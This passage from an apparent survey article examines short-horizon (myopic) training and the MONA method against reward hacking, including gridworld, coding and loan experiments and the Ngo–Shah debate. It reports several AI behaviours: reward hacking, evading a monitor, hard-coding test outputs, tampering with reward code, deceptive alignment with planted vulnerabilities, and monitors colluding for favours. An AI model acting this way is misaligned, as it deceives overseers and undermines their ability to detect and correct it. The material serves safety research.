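Camera Dropbox let Farquhar and colleagues vary the training horizon over more steps. The agent moves on a four-by-four grid for at most 50 steps per episode and loses 0.01 points per step. If pushing in one box takes 6 steps and the hack takes 15, for example, the intended behaviour earns 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 and the hack earns 2 − 0.15 = 1.85. The step penalties total at most 0.5, so an agent that counts reward from the whole episode always does better by hacking, provided it has time to finish.

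To create the approval, the researchers first found the best policy for a corrected reward, which gives 1 point for the first box and subtracts 1 point for each further box. They used this policy's continuation values as the overseer's forecasts and added random noise to represent a less reliable overseer. They then calculated how an agent would behave if it counted 1 step, 2 steps, and so on up to the full episode.

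With accurate approval, an agent with a one-step horizon pushed a single box into the hole as intended, but agents learned to block the camera more often as their horizons grew longer. With noisy approval, agents with very short horizons often failed to get any box into the hole. Those with intermediate horizons did what the designers wanted, and those with long horizons again hacked the reward. Even when the noise was large, some horizon gave good performance without hacking.

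Agents that received no approval hacked less than agents that received very noisy approval, but they needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all.

The safe range exists because the hack takes longer than the intended behaviour. In a version with four boxes, the researchers varied how many boxes the agent needed to block the camera. The more it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. In a real task, designers wouldn't know how long the shortest hack was, so they would have to choose the horizon cautiously. If a hack took no longer than the honest solution, any horizon that allowed the honest solution might also allow the hack.

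These agents calculated their policies exactly, but MONA also worked with a neural network trained by PPO. In one test, the network started with a policy that always hacked. MONA trained it to push in one box instead, in about as many steps as training from scratch took. This is good evidence that MONA removes the reward for hacking rather than just keeping agents from discovering the hack, since this network already used it.

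### Approval that depends on outcomes

In another two-step task, a model reviewed loan applications under a monitor meant to prevent it from basing decisions on the applicants' nationality. Ordinary training led the model to do so without triggering the monitor, but training with MONA did not.

Farquhar and colleagues then changed how they calculated the approval in the loan task. A frozen copy of the model, which did not learn during training, made the final decision, and the result replaced the rater's judgment of the first step as the approval. The agent still learned from one step at a time, but its decisions again depended on nationality. In the diagram, a chain of arrows now ran from the first action, through the frozen model's decision, to the reward for that first action. The agent could therefore gain by influencing the frozen model, though not by cooperating with its own later self.

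The distinction between single-step and multi-step hacks is also unclear in this experiment. Early in ordinary training, the agent's strategy worked about as well when a frozen model made the final decision, so it did not require the agent to learn a matching second step. Later, the agent found a better strategy that relied on coordination between its two steps.

The more the approval depends on actual outcomes, the closer MONA comes to ordinary training. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to set the approval, from the safest to the least safe:

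1. The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves and approves of actions that would help. This restricts the agent most, since the overseer must be able to complete the plan.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what it does next. The main experiments used this kind of approval, and the researchers expect it to be the right choice in many cases.
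3. The overseer relies on a better forecaster, such as a prediction market. Traders might foresee that a hack will earn high reward and bid up the forecast without telling the overseer why.
4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulator or in reality and uses the resulting reward. The agent could then set up a hack and steer the overseer into completing it unknowingly, much as it did with the frozen model.
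5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator. This prevents only hacks that depend on something the simulator leaves out.
6. The overseer lets the agent finish the task in reality and calculates the approval from the rewards it receives. This is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

A more accurate forecast is therefore not always safer. If the reward has a flaw, a perfect forecast of it includes the gains from exploiting that flaw. The ideal approval in Theorem C.3, which makes MONA perform as well as a full-horizon agent, also includes these gains, so it trains the agent to hack when a hack is the best policy for the measured reward. The gridworld agent avoided this because its approval came from a policy that was optimal for the corrected reward, which the designers of a real system would not have.

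### Hacks within a step and other limits

MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. In the second step of the coding task, the model can write code that checks for each test input and returns the expected output without solving the problem. Lindner told Filan that this sometimes happened with both methods, though more often with ordinary training, and that the length penalty limited it.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are often easier to detect and prevent. They advise making each step the largest unit that the overseer can judge accurately. Lindner reasoned that an agent has fewer ways to trick an overseer in one step than in ten. This depends on how much fits into a step. A single step could contain a whole computer program or a long report, and an agent that can do serious harm in one step needs smaller steps.

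Some reward hacks need only two steps. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models in text versions of well-known gridworlds, where the agent's reward differs from a hidden score for what the designers want. In a boat race, GPT-5-mini moved back and forth between two squares to collect the same reward repeatedly instead of going round the track. The model had not been trained on the game, but a training horizon of two moves would be long enough to reinforce this loop.

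Çağatan and Zhao also trained Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on some of these games. Reinforcement learning raised the reward the models received but did not improve the hidden score and sometimes lowered it. Assigning credit more precisely to individual actions did not solve the problem. They concluded that the models settled on strategies with quick rewards before they found the safe ones. They did not test MONA, but a short horizon without good approval would probably not help against a hack that is rewarded so quickly.

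The two-step language-model tasks also test the overseer's approval only in a limited way. The overseer judges only one early step, and the agent then finishes the task. In a project with hundreds of steps, small errors in the overseer's forecasts could add up, or the overseer might no longer understand what a step was for. The gridworld has longer episodes, but it is far simpler than a real project.

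A third language-model environment, which Farquhar and colleagues describe in an appendix, gave inconclusive results. Two agents, each with a private limit on what it could pay, bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each agent had the higher limit in half the auctions, so both could do well by taking turns winning at very low prices. The researchers expected agents to learn to take turns when trained on the outcome of the whole series, but not when trained on one auction at a time.

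The agents with the longer horizon tried several ways to coordinate, which raised their rewards, but they always went back to bidding up to their limits. The agents trained with MONA did the same. Because the longer horizon did not produce the unwanted behaviour, the experiment could not show whether the shorter one would have prevented it. The researchers think the learning set-up was probably at fault, because the episodes were much longer and several agents were learning at once.

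MONA will miss good plans that the overseer doesn't understand, such as the one behind AlphaGo's surprising move. Christiano had accepted the same drawback for approval-directed agents. Because of it, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time. They thought developers could still detect most reward hacking and correct it before it did serious harm, and advised them to improve their monitoring first. They allowed for exceptions where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and developers did not trust their monitors to catch them all. They also thought MONA may become necessary, though not sufficient, once important kinds of reward hacking go undetected or can't be corrected, perhaps because the agents themselves prevent correction.

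### Later tests and uses

Few researchers seem to have tested MONA since Farquhar and colleagues presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. Apparently, no published study has repeated the coding or loan experiments, and no developer has reported using MONA to train a released model. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of single replies is fairly similar, because it also rewards a single step based on approval, but it was common long before MONA.

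Other researchers still treat multi-step hacking as a largely open problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists MONA among possible remedies for deception by AI agents. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes a different remedy and leaves training over several turns to future work.

The advice to rely on monitoring may also be out of date. *SpecBench* (2026) reports that coding agents hacked the reward in roughly 70 to 84 per cent of cases on one set of tasks, depending on the model. The gap between their measured and real performance widened as they were allowed more steps. Those steps were taken during testing, so the results don't show that a shorter training horizon would have helped.

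*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), which has not been peer reviewed, is the one later test of MONA. Heath repackaged the gridworld code and asked what happens when the approval comes from an imperfect learned model instead of an ideal policy. He trained one simple classifier to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it would lead to a hack. The approval was the first classifier's probability minus the second's.

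| | Ordinary PPO | MONA with ideal approval | MONA with learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with reward hacking | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Episodes with the intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | about 1 million | about 1 million | 1,536 |

The figures for ordinary PPO and ideal approval come from data the MONA team released, so they confirm what the team reported but do not replicate it. Only the last column comes from a new experiment. It shows the best of several short runs, and Heath ran most settings only once.

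The absence of hacking in the last column is weak evidence of safety, because the agent had learned almost nothing. Its average score on the corrected reward was −0.363, while an agent that wandered for all 50 steps without pushing in a box would have scored −0.5. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at the task has no opportunity to hack, and that the learned approval may have been too poor to teach any coherent behaviour. Ordinary PPO might not have found the hack in 1,536 steps either. Training with learned approval for the full million steps would show whether the agent learns the task, learns the hack, or keeps failing.

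## Arguments over whether short horizons reduce or create risk

The MONA experiments concern small, known hacks. There is little direct evidence about short horizons in much more capable AI systems, so both sides argue mostly from what training would reward and what an agent could gain.

### Less to gain from power and deception

Gaining power usually requires some sacrifice at first. An AI system that wants more freedom later may have to hide its aims, follow instructions it would rather ignore, or gather money and computing power it doesn't yet need. Carlsmith's earlier report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), argues that long-term goals make such plans more attractive because the system has more time to acquire power and benefit from it. A system with only short-term goals has less reason to deceive its developers or collect resources, and may give up power once it has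 finished using it.

The same report warns that an extremely capable system could do great harm even in a short time. A horizon that is safe for one system may therefore be too long for a more capable one. A system might also interfere with how time is measured, for example by stopping and restarting its internal clock.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an agent that runs indefinitely but always plans only N steps ahead. It never works to gain a new capability that would take more than N steps to become useful, so overseers have fewer possible purposes to consider when they interpret its actions. Its designers can also tolerate mistakes in how it values the distant future, because events beyond N steps have no immediate effect on its choices. Holtman builds this limit into the planner, whereas training a neural network on short-horizon rewards doesn't guarantee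 that the network will plan only that far ahead.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AI. It lists short-horizon training among the designs that might prevent reward hacking even when developers fail to notice it. Another is the "satisficer", which takes the first action that scores above some threshold. Shah and colleagues expect designs like satisficers to reduce performance too much, because they weaken all of the agent's planning. Short-horizon training still lets the agent look for the best action within its horizon.

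Shah and colleagues worry most about deceptive alignment, in which an AI system knowingly pursues a long-horizon goal its developers don't want and disempowers people in order to achieve it. In their example, programmers reward a coding system based on how many of its changes they deploy. Its goal becomes getting changes deployed rather than writing good code. Once the programmers trust it and check its work less, it slips in a vulnerability that later lets it deploy code without review.

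With short-horizon training and approval, the system would get no reward for the deployments the vulnerability made possible. The vulnerability would have to look useful to a programmer when the system proposed it. Farquhar and colleagues add that a strategy the overseer can't understand probably has other drawbacks, so an agent has no reason to learn it even if the agent understands it. The overseer only needs to recognise a good step, not invent one. Shah and colleagues point out that a programmer can often see that a test covers an important case they would not have thought of.

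This protection is only partial. Shah and colleagues describe deceptive alignment as arising when training rewards some unwanted behaviour, the system generalises from it to an unwanted long-term goal, and the system is capable enough to plan towards that goal. A short training horizon mainly affects which behaviour training rewards. Shah and colleagues are least sure about the step to a long-term goal, and rate its likelihood anywhere from very unlikely to plausible.

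Evan Hubinger, who wrote *Open Problems with Myopia* with Xu, hopes for something more ambitious, an agent whose goal concerns only its own next output. For example, its goal might be to give the answer that a trusted group of people would give after long deliberation. To work out that answer, the agent might have to reason about events decades away. But Hubinger argues that it would have no motive to deceive anyone about those events, because it would have no stake in them. He does not claim that training the agent to imitate the group would be enough to produce that goal.

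### Ngo's objections and Shah's replies

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo published objections to myopic training. Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's plan, replied to most of them.

Ngo first objected that myopic training makes the overseer do the forecasting. Suppose an agent sends an email. In ordinary training, the overseer can wait for the response, then reward or penalise the result, and the algorithm passes the credit back to the email. In myopic training, the overseer has to judge the email when the agent sends it. AlphaGo's developers only had to define a win, whereas an overseer giving approval would have had to understand the value of each move. Ngo thought this would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades.

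Shah agreed that short horizons would be a serious handicap if people could specify rewards correctly. But training can't wait a century for feedback, so somebody has to forecast the effects of a plan that takes that long. He did not want to leave the forecast to an agent whose judgement of what is good might be wrong. He also expected overseers to have help from AI. In a debate between two models, for example, a human judge assisted by one model can oversee the other. The overseer could then be more capable than the agent, though too slow to do the agent's job.

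Ngo accepted that any method needs forecasts for plans lasting decades. But he pointed out that many consequences appear within minutes, and that developers could run most training in simulations, where waiting is little burden. In these cases, myopic training leaves out information that ordinary training can use.

### Turning approval into reward

Ngo's second objection was mathematical. It uses Q(s, a), the long-run value of an action that Q-learning estimates, which satisfies

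Q(s, a) = R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where R is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there (if chance affects the next state, the right-hand side is an average). Now let M(s, a) be the overseer's approval for each action. Putting M in place of Q and rearranging gives

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′).

An agent that maximises this reward over the whole episode prefers the same actions as a myopic agent that maximises M. The reward subtracts the best approval available at the next step, and summing the later rewards in ordinary training adds it back.

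The Grab/Share game shows the conversion at work. Let each step include player 1's move and player 2's reply, let γ be 1, and suppose that player 2 follows the backward-induction solution. An overseer who understands the game then gives these approvals:

| Player 1's move | Approval | Best approval at the next move | Converted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grab | −1 | 0 (game over) | −1 |
| Share | 4 | 3 | 1 |
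| Split | 3 | 0 (game over) | 3 |
| Keep | 2 | 0 (game over) | 2 |

The converted rewards are the points in the game, and the −1 for Grab includes player 2's punishment, so a myopic agent that learns from these approvals plays the same way as an ordinary agent that learns from the points. Ngo concluded that myopic training does not inherently prevent dangerous long-term behaviour. If ordinary training on some reward would favour gathering power, so would myopic training on an accurate forecast of that reward.

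Shah accepted the conversion but thought approval and reward still differ in practice because of the mistakes people make. Simple rewards that people write down often make power useful, because an agent can earn more of almost anything if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off. But an overseer who judges actions one at a time would seldom approve of an attempt to take control. Shah therefore thought small errors in approval were much less likely to encourage a catastrophe than small errors in reward.

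A mistake in the Grab/Share game illustrates part of his point. If the overseer wrongly gives Keep an approval of 10, a myopic agent that reaches the last move will keep when it should split. But the approval for Share is still 4, so the mistake doesn't make the agent any more likely to share. If the designers instead set the reward for Keep at 10, the return from Share rises from 4 to 1 + 10 = 11, and an ordinary agent would share even if Grab were worth 9. A mistake in the reward affects every earlier choice that could lead to it.

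This protection weakens if the overseer makes the same mistake when forecasting. An overseer who believes Keep is worth 10 might also give Share an approval of 11. Ngo similarly argued that the size of the error in the process that produces the approvals matters, not the number of individual approvals that are wrong.

Another participant in the discussion argued that the conversion isn't enough to show danger. Even random approvals have an equivalent reward, yet nobody would expect an agent that follows random scores to seek power. The MONA experiments don't contradict the conversion, because ordinary training in the coding task added the later reward without the subtraction in Ngo's formula. The conversion shows that a short horizon can't make bad approvals safe, but it doesn't show that realistic approvals are as dangerous as realistic rewards.

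### Manipulating the overseer

Shah had suggested that the overseer could watch a whole episode and then give separate approval for each action, which would reduce the burden of forecasting. Ngo replied that this would bring back the incentive to manipulate. If an agent's first ten actions mislead the overseer into thinking the outcome is excellent, the overseer will approve all ten, and training will reinforce them much as if the agent had received a large reward at the end.

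Shah conceded that if the worry is manipulation over N actions, the overseer should not let the agent take N actions before judging them. But he pointed out that rewards also fail without manipulation. In a boat race, for example, a person judging each action would not have approved of going in circles to collect points. MONA's loan experiment later supported Ngo's concern, since the unwanted behaviour returned when approval depended on an actual outcome.

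Ngo also doubted that judging early would solve the problem. He imagined an agent that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time, with propaganda in favour of AI spread across the later paragraphs. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book. A sufficiently detailed prediction would contain the propaganda and might influence the overseer, but without that detail the overseer can't reward plans that depend on it, such as building a rocket, where the overseer has to know months in advance which nuts and bolts will be needed.

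This dilemma assumes that manipulating an overseer takes no more detailed a forecast than judging useful work. Ngo allowed that a rough forecast might be enough for honest plans but not for manipulation. He thought this unlikely, because engineering usually depends more on exact details than persuasion does. Shah replied that overseers don't always judge an action by predicting its results. People often rely on habits and rules, as when they reject killing one person to provide organs for five others. Ngo doubted that such judgements could train an agent to find strategies that nobody had thought of.

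They also disagreed about whether an overseer would approve of an agent gathering power. Ngo imagined an overseer who approves of actions that lead to more berries. He argued that a competent overseer of this kind would approve of acquiring money, land and influence, because they all help an agent collect berries. Shah replied that the overseer would disapprove on seeing the agent try to take over the world. Ngo thought that an overseer who could notice this could also penalise it through an ordinary reward, but Shah maintained that people are better at judging actions than at setting rewards. Shah thought they mainly disagreed about whether people can judge an action without estimating how good its consequences are, and Ngo broadly accepted this description.

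### Tampering and the agent's own thinking

An agent might also change the program that calculates its reward. If it could do so at certain steps, ordinary training would encourage it to reach those steps, while myopic training would not. Ngo accepted this in theory but thought it would rarely matter, because an agent is unlikely to discover such a complicated act by accident. An agent that tampers with its training would probably have formed the intention beforehand, so developers would need to prevent that intention from forming.

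Shah and colleagues describe an experiment that suggests one way the intention to tamper with reward could form. Researchers trained language models in settings that rewarded minor misbehaviour, such as telling users what they wanted to hear. The models occasionally went on to alter the code that set their reward. This fits Ngo's view that tampering need not begin with random exploration. It also limits how much protection a short horizon can offer, because flattery is a single-step hack.

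Ngo and Shah agreed that myopic training need not produce a myopic agent, since an agent may learn to forecast long-term value to win approval. Shah added that he did not expect such training to make generally intelligent systems myopic, and he did not count myopia in the agent among its main benefits. His case rested on which actions training would reward. The studies of unintended foresight justify some caution about the agent's own thinking, although they involve much simpler agents or much shorter plans.

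### Harm beyond the horizon

An agent that ignores the distant future has no reason to prevent a disaster there, just as it has no reason to plan one. Suppose an agent runs an electricity grid and each episode lasts a day. Skipping a repair saves $1,000 today but creates a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million failure next month. The expected loss is $10,000, ten times the saving, yet daily rewards favour skipping the repair. Holtman observes that mistaken preferences about the far future become harmless, but correct ones also lose their effect, because the agent gives neither any weight.

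Carlsmith notes that developers already want their models to care about long-term consequences. A company training a chatbot to be harmless may give feedback only on short conversations, but it wants the chatbot to refuse to help with a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for ten years. People also expect an assistant doing a short task not to do something that would poison the drinking water a century later. Carlsmith suggests that people could protect the future by themselves considering the long-term effects of a model's proposals.

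Approval can add these effects to training only if the overseer foresees them. In the grid example, an engineer who knows a power line is worn could disapprove of skipping the repair, but one who doesn't know would approve of it every day. An ordinary agent with a longer horizon could learn from the failures if enough of them happened in training or in an accurate simulation.

Retaliation is another delayed harm. Suppose two rivals can each escalate a conflict in every round. Escalating brings 1 point immediately, but the rival's response takes away 2 points one step later. With a discount factor of γ, the move is worth 1 − 2γ, so an agent trained with γ below one half will learn to escalate. If both sides escalate in every round, each gains 1 point from its own move and loses 2 from the other's, a net loss of 1 point per round. An agent may therefore start a conflict that it would have avoided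 if its training had counted the response fully.

A short horizon could also make an agent less likely to escalate in a real conflict. Some attacks require long preparation or a first strike that brings heavy losses, and an agent that counts only immediate reward would accept neither. Whether it escalates too readily depends on whether the gains or the losses come first. None of the experiments described so far tests whether short-horizon training makes language models more likely to escalate.

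Opponents who look further ahead can exploit a short-sighted agent. Holtman treats this as a safety feature, because people could use it if they had to fight the agent. But fraudsters, hostile governments or other AI systems could use the same weakness. For example, if an agent that buys supplies counts only this month's costs, a seller could get it to sign a ruinous ten-year contract by making the first month cheap. An agent that protects something valuable could be tricked in the same way.

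### False confidence

Developers who believe a system is myopic may stop looking for signs of long-term plans and give it more access than they would give a system they distrusted. They could be wrong if the system kept long-term goals from earlier training, or if selection between agents lengthened the effective horizon, as in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues. Training on a short horizon would then have increased the risk, even if it slightly reduced the system's incentive to do harm.

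Ngo mentioned that myopic training can also reduce risk, because it forces overseers to examine each action, which makes them more likely to notice when they have encouraged something bad. He didn't think this justified the drawbacks, since overseers could watch an ordinary agent just as carefully. The benefit also largely disappears if an AI model gives most of the approvals and nobody checks them.

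Any safeguard can create false confidence, so this danger is more a reason to test short-horizon systems thoroughly than to avoid them. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* suggests that myopia may be easier to produce and check than other properties, because it is a fairly coarse feature of a system's goals. But no reliable check exists yet, and Hubinger, whose own plan depends on one, guessed that developing it would be the hardest part. Shah and colleagues combine short-horizon designs with monitoring, restricted access and other defences.

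### Cooperation and collusion

An agent that cares about later rounds has a reason to keep promises and avoid provoking its partners, which can sustain cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The same concern can also help agents collude. Pricing programs that gave more weight to future profit kept prices higher, so customers would have been better off with more short-sighted programs.

Similar reasoning applies when one AI system monitors another. Shah and colleagues warn that a misaligned monitor might choose not to report misconduct. Suppose a monitor earns 1 point for an honest report, but the system it watches offers a favour worth 3 points one step later in return for silence. With a discount factor of γ, silence is worth 3γ, so a monitor that maximises its discounted reward reports whenever γ is below one third. A shorter horizon makes this bargain less attractive. It would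 not prevent silence in return for a favour granted within the same step, or silence by a monitor that shared the other system's goals.

Reducing γ would weaken collusion, but it would also weaken any cooperation that depends on future rewards. A monitor might stop colluding but also stop building a useful working relationship with the people it serves. Developers could try to preserve honest cooperation by rewarding it when it happens, but they would then have to distinguish it from collusion.

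### Whether short-horizon systems can do useful work

Even a safe design would do little good if developers abandoned it for more useful ones. In a 2021 discussion with Hubinger, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that useful work would itself require long-range optimisation. His example was designing a molecular-scale machine that has to produce coherent effects over hours or days. He argued that the process that designs it must somewhere select for those later effects. In his view, building that process from short-sighted parts would not make the whole short-sighted, just as a process running on transistors can select for later effects even though no single transistor does.

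Hubinger agreed that such a system would have to reason about distant consequences, but denied that it would therefore have goals about them. It might consider those consequences only to work out what a trusted process would recommend. His critics replied that an accurate imitation of a process capable of deception would copy that capability, while an inaccurate one might avoid the deception but lose the abilities that made the process useful. Hubinger proposed imitating only a process that would not deceive. He admitted that the best-known candidate, an imagined hierarchy of people who answer questions by consulting one another, was probably not capable enough, and that developers would need a more powerful objective.

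Carlsmith also argues that a long-term task doesn't necessarily require an AI system with long-term goals. In his example, someone wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year but doesn't know how. An AI system suggests a plan and then each step in turn, and its only goal is the immediate reward for each suggestion. If the person can recognise good steps, the system gets the most reward by suggesting steps that actually lead to the money. Finding those steps takes superhuman foresight, but the system can do it without any goal beyond the next reward.

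People could carry out a long project with short-horizon agents by combining many short pieces of work. Carlsmith thinks much AI safety research would suit this approach, since models can write papers, run short experiments, find bugs and test defences without having long-term goals. He also expects some mistakes to do less damage than they would with a long-term planner. For example, a system that learns to persuade its overseer to reward bad plans would produce plans that look good but fail, rather than plans designed to help AI take over.

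The argument works only if the overseer can recognise a good step without waiting for the result. This seems reasonable for a bug in a computer program, which a test can often confirm immediately, but less plausible for an unfamiliar business strategy or AlphaGo's surprising move. Carlsmith acknowledges that some necessary tasks may be too hard to check, and developers may not be able to produce systems with only short-term goals. He also thinks someone could fairly easily turn a powerful short-horizon system into a dangerous long-term planner.

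How much short-horizon training reduces performance is still largely unknown. Models trained on short tasks often did badly on longer ones, but most of those experiments did not include approval for steps that would help later. Shah and colleagues expect that simple short-horizon training might produce agents incapable of long-term planning. They regard approval as a possible solution and call for more experiments to test whether it can compete with ordinary training.

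In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith expected commercial pressure to favour longer horizons because companies want to automate factories, scientific projects and whole businesses. He allowed that short-horizon systems could do parts of this work under human direction, but predicted pressure to remove people from more of the process. He also argued that reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps would tend to produce agents that look far ahead. By 2026, developers were training agents on long tasks such as software projects, and researchers were looking for ways to keep training stable as the tasks grew. This fits his prediction about demand, although developers rarely publish how far back their training assigns credit.

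In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during evaluations. These incidents can't show whether long training horizons were responsible, because the agents' abilities, tools and instructions, and the security of the test environments, could all have contributed. An agent can also carry out a long attack using skills and habits from earlier training, even if its last stage of training rewarded only one step at a time. To find out whether long horizons were responsible, researchers would have to run the same evaluations on otherwise identical agents with shorter training horizons.
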